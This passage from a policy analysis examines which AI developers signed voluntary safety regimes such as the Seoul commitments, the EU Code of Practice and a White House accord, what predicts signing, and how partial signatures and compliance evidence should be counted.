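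The accord is less demanding than the EU Code, since signatories don't have to define risk tiers, answer to a regulator or accept limits on their training data. Meta's decision to sign fits its record in 2026, when it also signed the New Delhi commitments and the EU's labelling code, neither of which required it to change much. However, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU Code but didn't sign the accord, so less demanding terms are not enough to attract every developer.

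The companies' home government was also asking. A developer may find it awkward to refuse a president at a lunch he is hosting, particularly this one, where he and Johnson discussed expanding data centres with the guests. This could explain xAI's signature well. It is less convincing for Meta, because Zuckerberg took the idea to the White House himself. Nadella and Bezos were under the same pressure but left without signing.

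The summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic probably influenced the accord's text, which includes a promise to prevent such incidents. But alarm about them may not have been Meta's main reason for signing, since it had still not signed the Code's safety chapter by 9 September, well after the first disclosures.

The fourth explanation, fear of binding law, has the most evidence. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models. Officials were considering a national AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Zuckerberg objected to the plan in a phone call with Trump later that month. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator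 plan* (2026) reports that he argued anyone appointed to the body should share the president's light-touch approach, but didn't ask Trump to drop the plan.

Musk, too, favoured a softer option. Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, which relays Politico's reporting, describes the proposed regulator as testing advanced models for security risks before release. Musk instead supported a voluntary arrangement suggested by the investor David Sacks and modelled on the film industry's trade association. The leaders of both companies that resisted the EU Code had thus favoured lighter oversight in the American debate about six weeks before they signed the accord, which created no regulator.

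They may also have been thinking about the next Congress. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported three days after the lunch that industry leaders were bracing for Democrats to take control. A voluntary accord could make new laws look less urgent, or give lawmakers a mild text to start from.

However, Constantin (2026) observed in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that every binding review of AI proposed in Washington had become voluntary. A company that expected this to continue had little reason to fear regulation. The accord also raises the possibility of turning its steps into law, which is odd if Zuckerberg only wanted to prevent regulation, although another signatory may have insisted on including that.

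We can't separate these explanations using one event, because all four conditions were present on the same day. We could isolate the effect of the terms if, for example, the White House asked the same companies to sign the EU Code's safety chapter, and the effect of the convener if the Commission offered them the one-page accord.

Meta signed the New Delhi pledge even though it came from a foreign government, before the summer's incidents and without any obvious threat of law. This is slight evidence that light terms are enough to get Meta to sign, though sharing evidence about jobs is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to a safety audit. We can't make the same comparison for xAI because we don't know whether India asked it to sign.

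The six companies may not have shared a motive for signing the accord. By mid-September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning their own FINRA-style standards body, similar to the kind Zuckerberg had objected to in August. Anthropic may have signed the accord as a first step towards binding rules, and Meta to delay them.

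## What predicts which developers join

A developer's home country is the best predictor of which regimes it joins, partly because two of the four regimes have members from only one country. Among American companies, those that had already published the most about their safety practices were the most likely to sign the EU Code. No predictor works for every company, and Meta is an exception to several.

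### Fifteen developers and four regimes

The table uses the latest dated lists: June 2026 for Seoul and the Forum, July 2025 for the Chinese commitments and 9 September 2026 for the EU Code. "Held out" means a developer could have joined and didn't. "Absent" means it wasn't eligible or no invitation is on record. "Unknown" means there isn't enough public information to tell, usually because nobody has said whether the developer applied or would have qualified.

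| Developer | Seoul commitments | Frontier Model Forum | Chinese commitments | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Joined | Joined | Absent | Joined |
| Anthropic | Joined | Joined | Absent | Joined |
| Google | Joined | Joined | Absent | Joined |
| Microsoft | Joined | Joined | Absent | Joined |
| Amazon | Joined | Joined | Absent | Joined |
| Meta | Joined | Joined | Absent | Held out |
| xAI | Joined | Unknown | Absent | Partly joined |
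| Nvidia | Joined | Unknown | Absent | Held out |
| IBM | Joined | Unknown | Absent | Joined |
| Cohere | Joined | Unknown | Absent | Joined |
| Mistral | Joined | Unknown | Absent | Joined |
| Naver | Joined | Unknown | Absent | Unknown |
| Zhipu | Joined | Unknown | Joined | Held out |
| DeepSeek | Absent | Unknown | Joined | Held out |
| Alibaba | Absent | Unknown | Joined | Held out |

Every "held out" is in the last column, for the EU Code. Any provider can sign the Code, so a missing name is evidence that the provider chose not to. The Seoul governments and the Forum don't publish their invitations or rejections, so a developer missing from their lists may never have had the choice. The table therefore doesn't show that the Code is the least popular regime.

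### How far the lists overlap

Of the 20 Seoul signatories, the European Commission's September 2026 list includes eight in full and one for a single chapter. The other 11 are not on it.

| Home region | Seoul signatories | Signed the EU Code in full | Signed one chapter | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 12 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Europe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Asia and the Gulf | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
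| Total | 20 | 8 | 1 | 11 |

Of the twelve North American companies on the Seoul list, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed every chapter of the EU code of practice. xAI signed one chapter, and Inflection, Magic, Meta and Nvidia signed none. Mistral is the only European company on the list. The seven from Asia and the Gulf are 01.AI, G42, MiniMax, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

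All six Forum members signed in Seoul, and five of them signed the Code. Three of the 22 Chinese companies on the Alliance's list signed in Seoul, and none has signed the Code.

A Seoul signature was a poor guide to whether a company would sign the Code, which had a regulator behind it, when it became available a year later. Of the 21 companies that signed the Code in full, 13 are also not Seoul signatories. Most of those 13 are small, and the two governments behind the Seoul commitments may not have thought to ask them.

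### Home country and convener

A government can probably get signatures more easily from its own companies. Two membership lists fit this expectation, since only Chinese companies have signed the Chinese commitments and only American companies belong to the Forum. But the Alliance recruited in China, and the Forum's existing members decide who joins, so both lists may reflect whom the organisers wanted more than what the developers were willing to accept.

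The Seoul list is a better test because its organisers sought signatories abroad. Two of the 20 signatories are South Korean and none is British (though Google's AI laboratory is based in London), so the other 18 signed a text from foreign governments. A foreign convener is evidently not a major obstacle to signing when the text requires little at first.

Companies don't always follow their own government, and Microsoft is the best example. It signed the European Commission's Code in full, and the US administration complained that the Commission had forced American companies to sign. A year later, Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House lunch, but the company didn't sign the president's accord.

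None of the seven companies from Asia and the Gulf signed the Code. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose, also found that none of those from outside Europe and the United States had signed any part of it. Cohere, a Canadian company that the index didn't score, did sign.

We can't tell why the Asian and Gulf companies stayed out. They may do too little business in Europe to make signing worthwhile, or they may distrust a foreign regulator. Some may have no general-purpose model on the EU market, and so no reason to sign.

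### European law and European sales

The AI Act gives companies a strong reason to sign the Code, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI signed and Meta didn't, since the law binds both. More useful predictors are how much a company could lose in Europe and how soon the law applies to its models. Experts cited by Arab48 advise looking at a model's type and release date as well as its developer's name, because type and date determine which duties apply. A company with only older models has until August 2027 to comply, so it has less reason to hurry.

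European sales seem to predict reasonably well which developers sign, although the developers don't publish comparable figures. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services across the EU and have signed. Inflection and Magic presumably sell very little there and haven't signed. DeepSeek and Zhipu have European users but earn nothing from free downloads, so they have less revenue to protect.

Meta is the obvious counterexample. It has not signed, though it has an enormous European business and released Muse Spark in the EU on the day the model launched. Large sales may even make refusing easier, since a rich company can afford to prove compliance in its own way. That would help explain why so many signatories are small.

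All 20 companies accepted the Seoul text, which has no legal backing, but only eight accepted all of the legally backed EU Code. The Code also asks for much more, so this comparison can't show whether legal backing attracts or deters companies. Still, the prospect of an easier relationship with a regulator wasn't enough to bring in every company that had accepted the Seoul text.

### The price of one term

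xAI provides the clearest case of specific terms driving a decision. It accepted the safety chapter, called the copyright provisions an over-reach, and signed accordingly. Meta may have had similar worries about copyright.

If these worries were decisive in most cases, we would expect the developers most secretive about their training data to have stayed out. We can check this roughly with the transparency index, which measured how much each developer disclosed about acquiring its data.

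| Developer | Score for disclosing data acquisition | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | Signed in full |
| Google | 33% | Signed in full |
| Meta | 33% | Did not sign |
| Anthropic | 25% | Signed in full |
| Amazon | 17% | Signed in full |
| Alibaba | 17% | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek | 17% | Did not sign |
| OpenAI | 8% | Signed in full |
| Mistral | 0% | Signed in full |
| xAI | 0% | Signed one chapter |

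A company's secrecy is a poor predictor of whether it joins. Mistral accepted all three chapters of the Code despite disclosing nothing, while Meta accepted none even though it disclosed as much as Google. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from saying much about their data, but a secretive company can still sign the Code because the documentation goes to the AI Office and business customers rather than the public.

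This check is imperfect because we can't infer how a company collected its data from its silence in 2025. A developer with a lot to hide might disclose as little as one that is merely cautious. The burden of the copyright terms could therefore still matter for some companies. It explains xAI's choice much better than Meta's, since Meta also turned down the chapters that were easier to comply with.

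### Practices already in place

It is easier to promise what you already do. Two sets of figures support this explanation for the EU Code.

By METR's count, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had a safety framework by December 2025. Six of the 12 signed the Code in full, all of them after publishing their frameworks, and xAI signed one chapter. Of the eight without a framework, only IBM and Mistral signed.

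The scores for keeping the 2023 White House promises separate the companies more sharply. Wang and colleagues based them on evidence from before the Code existed, so signing can't have raised them. The seven companies that later signed the Code in full averaged about 68%, and the other nine just over 40%. The four highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, all signed. This comparison slightly overstates how well the scores predict signing, because some of the nine, such as Palantir, aren't known for training general-purpose models and may have had no reason to sign.

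Prior practice does not predict every decision. Amazon and Meta had the same score, 66.7%, and made opposite decisions. Nvidia stayed out despite scoring 50%, higher than the 43% scored by Cohere, which signed. G42 and Naver had published safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit, but neither has signed the Code. Prior practice therefore seems mainly useful for predicting what North American companies do.

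General openness is a weaker guide than safety practice. In the transparency index, companies that had signed at least part of the Code scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that hadn't, on a scale of 100. But most of that gap comes from IBM, which scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Without IBM the gap falls to about four points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, scored 66 and didn't sign, while Mistral scored 18 and did. (One of the people who lead the index, Rishi Bommasani, was also an author of the Code.)

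A later comparison found an even smaller difference. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models on transparency, 18 of them from signatories. The signatories' models averaged 27.6 and the others 26.3. Signatories explained more about how to use and deploy their models but less about training data and computing power. By then the signatories had been in the Code for most of a year, so the small gap also suggests that signing hadn't made them much more open with the public.

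### Open weights and business customers

Open-weight developers look much less likely to sign. The transparency index classified each developer by its flagship model as of May 2025. Of the five with open-weight flagships (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta), only IBM has signed. Of the eight with closed flagships, six signed in full, xAI signed one chapter, and the image-model developer Midjourney did not sign.

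A plausible reason for this is that the Act exempts some open-source models without systemic risk from its documentation duties, so their developers gain less from the transparency chapter. Developers of open-weight models with systemic risk get no such exemption, and they would struggle to keep a promise to withdraw a model.

Three of the five open-weight developers are Chinese or Israeli. Of the two American ones, IBM and Meta, one joined and one did not. We can't tell whether Alibaba and DeepSeek stayed out because they release weights or because they are Chinese. The same problem applies to Zhipu.

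Mistral is the best counterexample, since it releases many open-weight models and still accepted the whole Code. The index counts it as closed because its flagship at the time, Mistral Medium 3, was available only through an interface. Nvidia fits the pattern, because it releases open weights and hasn't signed.

The same index suggests that the type of customer a developer serves also predicts whether it joins. It classified a developer as business-facing if it offered an API for its flagship model but no mobile app, consumer-facing if it offered only an app, and hybrid if it offered both.

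| Customers | Developers | Signed the EU Code in full |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM, Writer | 3 of 4 |
| Both | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 4 of 7, and xAI signed one chapter |
| Consumers | Meta, Midjourney | 0 of 2 |

A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has good reason to ask about training data and safety tests. A developer that signs the Code promises these customers documentation. Someone using a chatbot on their phone is much less likely to ask for this information.

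With only two consumer companies, this could easily be a coincidence. Meta may soon provide a better test, because it now sells API access to its most capable models and so has a new reason to reassure business customers. If it signs the Code in 2027, the change in customers will look more important than it does now.

### Peers and earlier pledges

Companies may join a regime because their closest competitors have joined it, or because belonging to one body makes it easier to join another. Five of the six Forum members signed the Code in full, compared with three of the 14 Seoul signatories outside the Forum.

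The apparently strong effect of Forum membership is hard to separate from location, because all six members are American. Among the 12 North American companies on the Seoul list, five of the six Forum members signed in full, and so did two of the six others. If those seven signatures were distributed at random among the 12 companies, Forum members would receive at least five about one time in eight, so the gap could easily be chance. The Forum also admits rich companies with a safety record, which may have been more likely to sign anyway.

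The Forum's members also resemble each other in what they disclose. In the transparency index, OpenAI and Anthropic got the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. Meta matched none of those four on more than 68. The index didn't score Microsoft. Meta's pattern of disclosure was therefore already unlike its peers' when it refused the Code. The index found no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

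Companies that joined the White House commitments early have also been more likely to join other regimes. All seven in the first group, from July 2023, later signed the Seoul commitments, and five of them signed the EU Code in full. Of the eight in the September 2023 group, three signed the Seoul commitments, and two of those three signed the Code. Apple, the last to join the White House commitments, has signed neither.

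Wang and colleagues found that the first group also scored higher on documenting that it kept its promises, averaging 69.0% against the second group's 44.6%. They suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If that is right, signing early mostly reflects what kind of company signed, and a government shouldn't expect Salesforce to behave like Anthropic just because it was invited sooner.

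Inflection is the clearest exception. It was in the first White House group and signed in Seoul, but it has no published safety framework and hasn't signed the Code.

A developer that cooperates with one voluntary request may refuse another. The index's researchers asked 23 developers to report on their own transparency. Meta was one of the seven that agreed, at about the time the Code was being finished, but it did not sign the Code. Microsoft and Cohere declined to report and then signed the Code.

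### Chief executives' politics

Meta, xAI and Nvidia are the only American developers in the table that didn't sign the Code in full, and all three signed the White House accord. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk resisted plans for a stronger American regulator in 2026, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support for the accord. The three men's politics therefore seem to predict their companies' choices in all three cases.

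The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of what we know about the three men's views dates from a year after their companies decided whether to sign the Code. The explanation is also partly circular, since we infer a chief executive's politics largely from what his company signs. It would be more convincing if a ranking of the chief executives by their attitude to regulation, made in early 2025, had predicted which companies signed.

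Dislike of European regulators alone probably does not explain which developers refuse to sign the Code. Musk's company, xAI, accepted the longest chapter, and Google signed the Code after publicly criticising it in much the same terms as Meta.

Politics may have mattered more for the accord, which the president promoted in person, but its signatories included Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who had called for government guardrails.

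### What researchers learned from the 33/50 programme

Researchers have studied older voluntary programmes with far more companies. The closest parallel is 33/50, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran from 1991 to 1995. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The promises weren't enforceable, and the agency assured companies it wouldn't penalise them for staying out or missing their targets. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) treat it as a programme with no specific incentive for taking part, so it is closer to the Seoul commitments than to the EU Code.

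By March 1994 the agency had invited more than 8,000 companies, and nearly 1,200 had joined. The economists Seema Arora and Timothy Cason analysed over 7,000 of the invited companies, including about 1,100 participants, and described the results in *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, published in *Resources*. They had enough companies to examine one trait while holding others constant, which nobody can do with 20 AI developers.

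| Who was likelier to join 33/50 | Do AI developers show the same pattern? |
|---|---|
| Companies with many employees and large toxic releases | Partly. The largest American developers mostly signed the EU Code, but Meta and Nvidia didn't, and many very small companies did |
| Industries that advertise heavily, a sign of contact with consumers | Apparently not. Business-facing developers have signed more often |
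| Industries with strong trade associations | Possibly, given the Forum's record |
| Companies already in Green Lights, another EPA programme | Yes. The first White House group kept joining |
| Companies with lower releases relative to their sales, in some circumstances | Unclear. These companies faced lower costs, but no comparable figures exist for AI |

In *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?*, Arora and Cason (1996) also found that the large companies with the greatest releases were the most likely to take part, and concluded that the programme had strong potential for this reason. The same pattern in AI would be encouraging, because a regime that attracts the developers of the most powerful models can do a lot of good with few members. The Seoul commitments attracted most of these developers, but DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

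The difference over consumers is probably real, because the two kinds of customer want different things. After the first official pollution figures came out, a newspaper advertisement listed the worst polluters by name, where shoppers could see it, but very few people choose a chatbot by checking whether its developer has signed the EU Code.

The most useful lesson may be about recruitment. The agency consulted extensively with the first 555 companies it invited, and at one point as many as 60% of them took part. It had much less contact with the roughly 6,000 companies it invited later, and fewer than 15% of those joined. The agency had chosen the first group for its large releases, so contact doesn't explain the whole gap, but Arora and Cason considered its intensity a significant factor in its own right.

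Governments probably put more effort into recruiting some AI developers than others. The White House invited a handful of chief executives to lunch with the president. The organisers of the Seoul summit approached Chinese companies only after realising that the list of signatories would need some. A developer may therefore be missing from a regime because nobody tried hard to recruit it, and we have no record of those efforts for any of the four regimes.

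Innes and Sam (2008) found that companies in states with larger environmentalist constituencies were more likely to join 33/50. Similarly, AI developers based where the public is more concerned about AI could be more likely to sign, although nobody has tested this.

Some companies may also have hoped that joining would make the agency more lenient with them, but the limited evidence suggests that it didn't. Of 23 companies fined in 1993 under the main law on toxic substances, eight were participants, and those eight received the highest fines. Signatories of the EU Code have more reason to hope for leniency, because the Commission has openly offered them different supervision.

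### Responsible Care and the theory of clubs

The American chemical industry began its own programme, Responsible Care, after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,500 people in 1984. Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to join. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the official inventory of toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies, and found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

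AI companies seem to show the opposite pattern. In Wang and colleagues' study, the six Forum members averaged 74.4% for keeping their White House promises, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. This looks encouraging because the Forum, like Responsible Care, has no published system of punishments.

But King and Lenox had figures for toxic releases, while Wang and colleagues could score only what companies chose to publish. A large developer with a policy team and lawyers will do well on published documents even if its models are no safer than others. Forum members had also passed an admission test, whereas Responsible Care included all of the association's members. Until somebody measures the safety of AI developers as directly as the inventory measured pollution, we can't rule out that the Forum has the same problem as Responsible Care.

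In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) and related work, the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash explain more generally who joins. They treat a voluntary programme as a club whose members do more than the law requires and in return share a good reputation that outsiders can't use. A club with strict rules earns a better reputation but attracts fewer companies. If a club doesn't check on its members, some will break the rules and the reputation will lose its value for everyone.

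This describes the four regimes fairly well. Joining Seoul required little, so many different developers signed, but signing now does less for their reputations because many never published the framework they had promised. The EU Code requires more and attracted fewer of the same companies, but it gives signatories an approved way to prove compliance that outsiders don't have. The Forum shares information about threats, its most practical benefit, almost exclusively with its members.

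The theory predicts the choices of individual companies less well. A developer that already has a good reputation for safety should need the club's reputation least, yet Anthropic, which outside reviewers grade highest, joins nearly everything open to it. Microsoft and Amazon chose not to sign the White House accord, even though its terms were lighter than the EU Code's and it came with a photograph beside the president. They may have judged that a promise nobody checks wouldn't improve their reputation, which is consistent with the theory, but the theory could have explained their signing just as easily.

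### Why the evidence can't settle the question

Arora and Cason tested which companies joined 33/50, but there seems to be no similar study of AI pledges. Wang and colleagues come closest, though their sample contains only companies that signed.

The small number of developers makes it difficult to study which traits predict joining. Twenty Seoul signatories are enough to show a pattern, but too few to separate the effects of traits that often occur together. The companies that sign most often tend to be American, rich, early to publish safety frameworks and members of the Forum. Meta is the only company with all four traits that refused the Code, so much of what we know about their separate effects depends on one company with a history of disputes with the EU.

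Testing many predictors on so few companies will also turn up some that fit by chance. The chief executives' politics fit the American developers perfectly, for example, but that could be chance. A predictor deserves more trust if it was chosen before the result was known, or if it works for a second regime. Prior safety practice meets the first condition, since the scores came from evidence older than the Code. It does less well on the second, because Zhipu and MiniMax signed in Seoul without a framework.

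The most serious gap in the evidence is which companies were invited, and it is also the easiest to fill. The British and South Korean governments know which Chinese companies they approached in 2024 and how each one replied. If Alibaba declined to join the Seoul commitments, it is a hold-out, and the case for nationality as a predictor is stronger. If it was never invited, its absence reflects only the organisers' choices. The Forum could likewise publish how many companies have applied and how many it turned away, without naming any.

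The next revision of the EU Code will provide new evidence, because signatories will have to decide whether to sign again. By then they will have worked under the first version for a couple of years and will know how the Commission uses its powers. Researchers could record their predictions beforehand, which nobody seems to have done in 2025.

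## Whether partial signing counts as participation

A company that signs part of a regime participates in that part. xAI signed the EU Code's chapter on severe risks but not those on transparency and copyright, a difference that a single percentage for the whole Code hides. Signing is also a poor guide to conduct, since companies that signed the full Code ranked both first and last in the latest safety grades. Letting companies sign individual chapters has probably helped in the EU, where the AI Act still covers the subjects of any chapters they decline. It would be riskier under the Seoul commitments, which have no legal backing.

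### Four meanings of participation

"Participation" can mean at least four things. The table applies each meaning to xAI and Meta, the two large American developers that objected most loudly to the Code.

| Meaning | xAI and the EU Code | Meta and the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Being listed | Yes, with a note that it signed one chapter | No |
| Being bound by the terms that matter for a given risk | Yes for severe risks, no for copyright | No |
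| Doing what the text asks | Partly: it has a safety framework, but without defined risk tiers | Partly: it publishes a safety framework and reports on its models |
| Accepting outside checks | It promised the AI Office its unredacted safety documents | It made no such promise, though the AI Office can demand information under the AI Act |

"Bound" here means bound by a public promise. The Code creates no legal obligations, and the AI Act binds both companies anyway.

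Being listed is the easiest of the four to check, but it can mean very little. For example, the French president's declaration of November 2026 promises shutdown mechanisms, but Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it lacks enforcement power. The list of signatories doesn't show whether any of them would shut a model down.

Whether a company is bound depends on which risk you care about. A newspaper that wants to keep crawlers off its website should look at the copyright chapter, and an official worried about biological weapons should look at the safety chapter. They could correctly reach opposite conclusions about xAI.

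### Counting seven American developers

Of seven leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the EU Code in full, xAI has signed one chapter, and Meta has signed none of it. The share that participates therefore ranges from five in seven to six in seven, depending on how much we count xAI's partial signature.

| How we count xAI | xAI's share | Participation among the seven |
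|---|---|---|
| Only full signatures count | 0 | 5 of 7, or 71% |
| Each chapter counts equally | 1 of 3 | 5.33 of 7, or 76% |
| Each measure counts equally | 32 of 40 | 5.80 of 7, or 83% |
| Each commitment counts equally | 10 of 12 | 5.83 of 7, or 83% |
| Any signature counts | 1 | 6 of 7, or 86% |

Measures are the specific steps under each commitment. The overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu lists one commitment and three measures for transparency, one commitment and five measures for copyright, and ten commitments and 32 measures for safety and security. Oliver and Bommasani, who led the transparency chapter, also list three measures for it in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

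xAI made the same promise in every row, yet its own share of the Code ranges from a third to five sixths if we give partial credit. These figures depend heavily on how the drafters divided the text. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for systemic-risk models instead of ten, plus two for all providers. Under that division, xAI's single chapter would have been 16 commitments out of 18, or 89% of the Code.

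The participation rate also depends on which companies are counted. Nvidia is American, trains its own models and hasn't signed. If we add it to the group, participation falls to between 63% and 75%.

We can avoid the fractions and get more useful answers by asking about one risk at a time. Six of the seven companies have accepted the Code's terms on severe risks, and five have accepted its terms on copyright. A musician who thinks xAI trained Grok on her songs gets nothing from xAI's promises about cyberattacks, so telling her that xAI has accepted 83% of the Code would be misleading.

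### Why a small provider can look more committed than xAI

The European Commission lists 21 companies without qualification and puts xAI in a separate note underneath. Some of the 21 have probably promised much less on safety than xAI, although a reader would naturally assume from the list that all of them have promised more.

A small company without a systemic-risk model can accept everything that applies to it by signing the transparency and copyright chapters, which contain two commitments and eight measures. If it releases only free, open-source models, only the copyright commitment applies, compared with ten safety commitments for xAI.

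A small provider may also choose to sign the safety chapter, but the public list doesn't show which ones have.

Duties vary even among companies that have accepted the safety chapter. The commitment to protect models from theft doesn't cover those less capable than a model anyone can already download. Smaller companies may also send the AI Office less detailed reports.

The small provider in this example has accepted 100% of the terms that apply to it, while xAI has accepted 83% of the commitments. But xAI has promised to do much more about dangerous models, which the percentage doesn't show because it measures only how willing a company was to accept its share of the text.

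### Other kinds of partial participation

A company can sign a whole text and then carry out only some of it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight Seoul signatories that never published the safety framework they promised, while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six. The counts differ over IBM and Samsung, which published something else, so even counting who published requires a decision about partial credit.

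Publishing late is another kind of partial participation. xAI and Nvidia both missed the Seoul deadline and are missing from a count made in March 2025, but they appear in one made in December. A late framework still has some value, but it can't guide the release of models that came out before it. As Stelling and colleagues point out, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

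Companies can also meet some of a regime's terms without signing it. Meta's safety framework scored 21% in the same study, slightly above Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft (18%) and Amazon (18%), which all signed the Code in full. Meta's work deserves credit, but it is easier to abandon because Meta hasn't promised it to a regulator.

A company can meet a term because the term doesn't apply to it. In Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, companies scored best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92.2%. Fourteen of the 16 got full marks, many of them because they didn't make audio or image models. The eight that did averaged 83.9%.

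### What studies of conduct have found

Two studies come closest to measuring whether companies do what they promised. Neither directly tests compliance with the EU Code, because signatories' reports to the AI Office are confidential.

Wang and colleagues had two researchers separately score every company on all 30 indicators, for a total of 480 decisions each. The two agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording, so the people who wrote the commitments are responsible for some of the uncertainty about whether companies kept them.

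The number of companies that count as sharing information depends on whether membership is enough or action is required. All 16 companies (100%) got the point for joining an information-sharing forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic (12.5%) got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the institute access to their models.

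The scoring was also generous in places. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did things that undermined them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

In an earlier check described by Wang and colleagues, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven White House signatories what they had done in the year since signing. All but Inflection replied. They had made progress on testing and watermarking, but there was less evidence that they were sharing information or reporting publicly.

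The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers more recent conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine developers in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The institute averaged the grades in each area and then averaged the six area scores. The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Developer | EU Code | Seoul commitments | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed in full | Signed | 2.66 |
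| OpenAI | Signed in full | Signed | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed in full | Signed | 2.01 |
| Meta | Declined | Signed | 1.32 |
| Zhipu | Not signed | Signed | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | Not signed | 0.87 |
| xAI | Signed one chapter | Signed | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Signed in full | Signed | 0.33 |

The four full signatories average 1.82, compared with 0.89 for the four developers that signed no part of the Code, so signing goes with better grades overall. But signing doesn't reliably predict a particular company's grade. Mistral came last even though it signed the whole Code, and Meta, which refused to sign, came fourth. xAI, the only partial signatory, scored half as much as Meta.

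Part of the gap is circular, because signing the Code is itself one of the 37 indicators. The effect should be small. The Code is one of ten indicators in one of six areas, so if reviewers weighted the ten equally, it could add at most about 0.07 to a company's score. (They were free to weight them differently.)

Disclosure is a bigger problem. The institute surveyed every developer, and the four that didn't respond, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, have the four lowest scores. They may be the least careful developers, or they may have done safety work that the reviewers never saw. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could enforce the AI Act, so the index can't show whether enforcement has changed signatories' behaviour.

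According to the institute, OpenAI, a full signatory, answered in the survey that it had no written requirement to notify any external body about serious incidents, although the Code's safety chapter requires such reports. OpenAI may have an unwritten process, or may have understood the question more narrowly. Anthropic, by contrast, has a compliance document explaining how it will identify and report incidents under EU and Californian law.

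Stelling and colleagues score the text of safety frameworks, which is less direct evidence of what companies do. But they also compared successive versions and found that xAI's final framework dropped the specific capability thresholds in its draft. The final version came out about three weeks after xAI announced that it would sign the safety chapter. Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, according to the tracker AI Lab Watch, which the study cites.

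xAI departed from the Code shortly after agreeing to it because the Code requires measurable risk tiers. The company may have meant to replace the thresholds with something better, but its framework still lacked defined tiers in June 2026.

Scores also depend on what researchers assess. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. AI Lab Watch covers a wider range of safety work than the frameworks alone.

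### Who checks

Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, so accepting outside checks is a separate kind of participation. Even under the EU Code, a regulator that receives a document still has to verify its contents.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the newsletter, also wants stricter enforcement, but their point is fair. The Commission does have some expert help, including advice from a scientific panel of 60 specialists, according to Arab48.

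The Commission has also begun to ask more questions. In November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details about their recent safety incidents, namely how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have promised to hire an external auditor. That is five of the same seven companies, or 71%. The same number signed the EU Code in full, but only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did both.

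The accord doesn't specify who will choose the auditors, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes. A company that picks its own auditor and sets the audit's scope can agree to an outside audit with little risk of failing it.

### The case for allowing partial signing

The main argument for partial signing is that it brings in companies that would otherwise refuse. xAI objected to the copyright provisions, so it would probably have rejected an all-or-nothing Code. The Commission would then have had safety promises from five of the seven American developers instead of six. It would have had none from xAI, whose poor safety grades make a regulator's attention especially useful.

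We also learn more from a partial signature than from a refusal. We know which chapters xAI could accept, but we have to guess which parts of the Code Meta objected to most.

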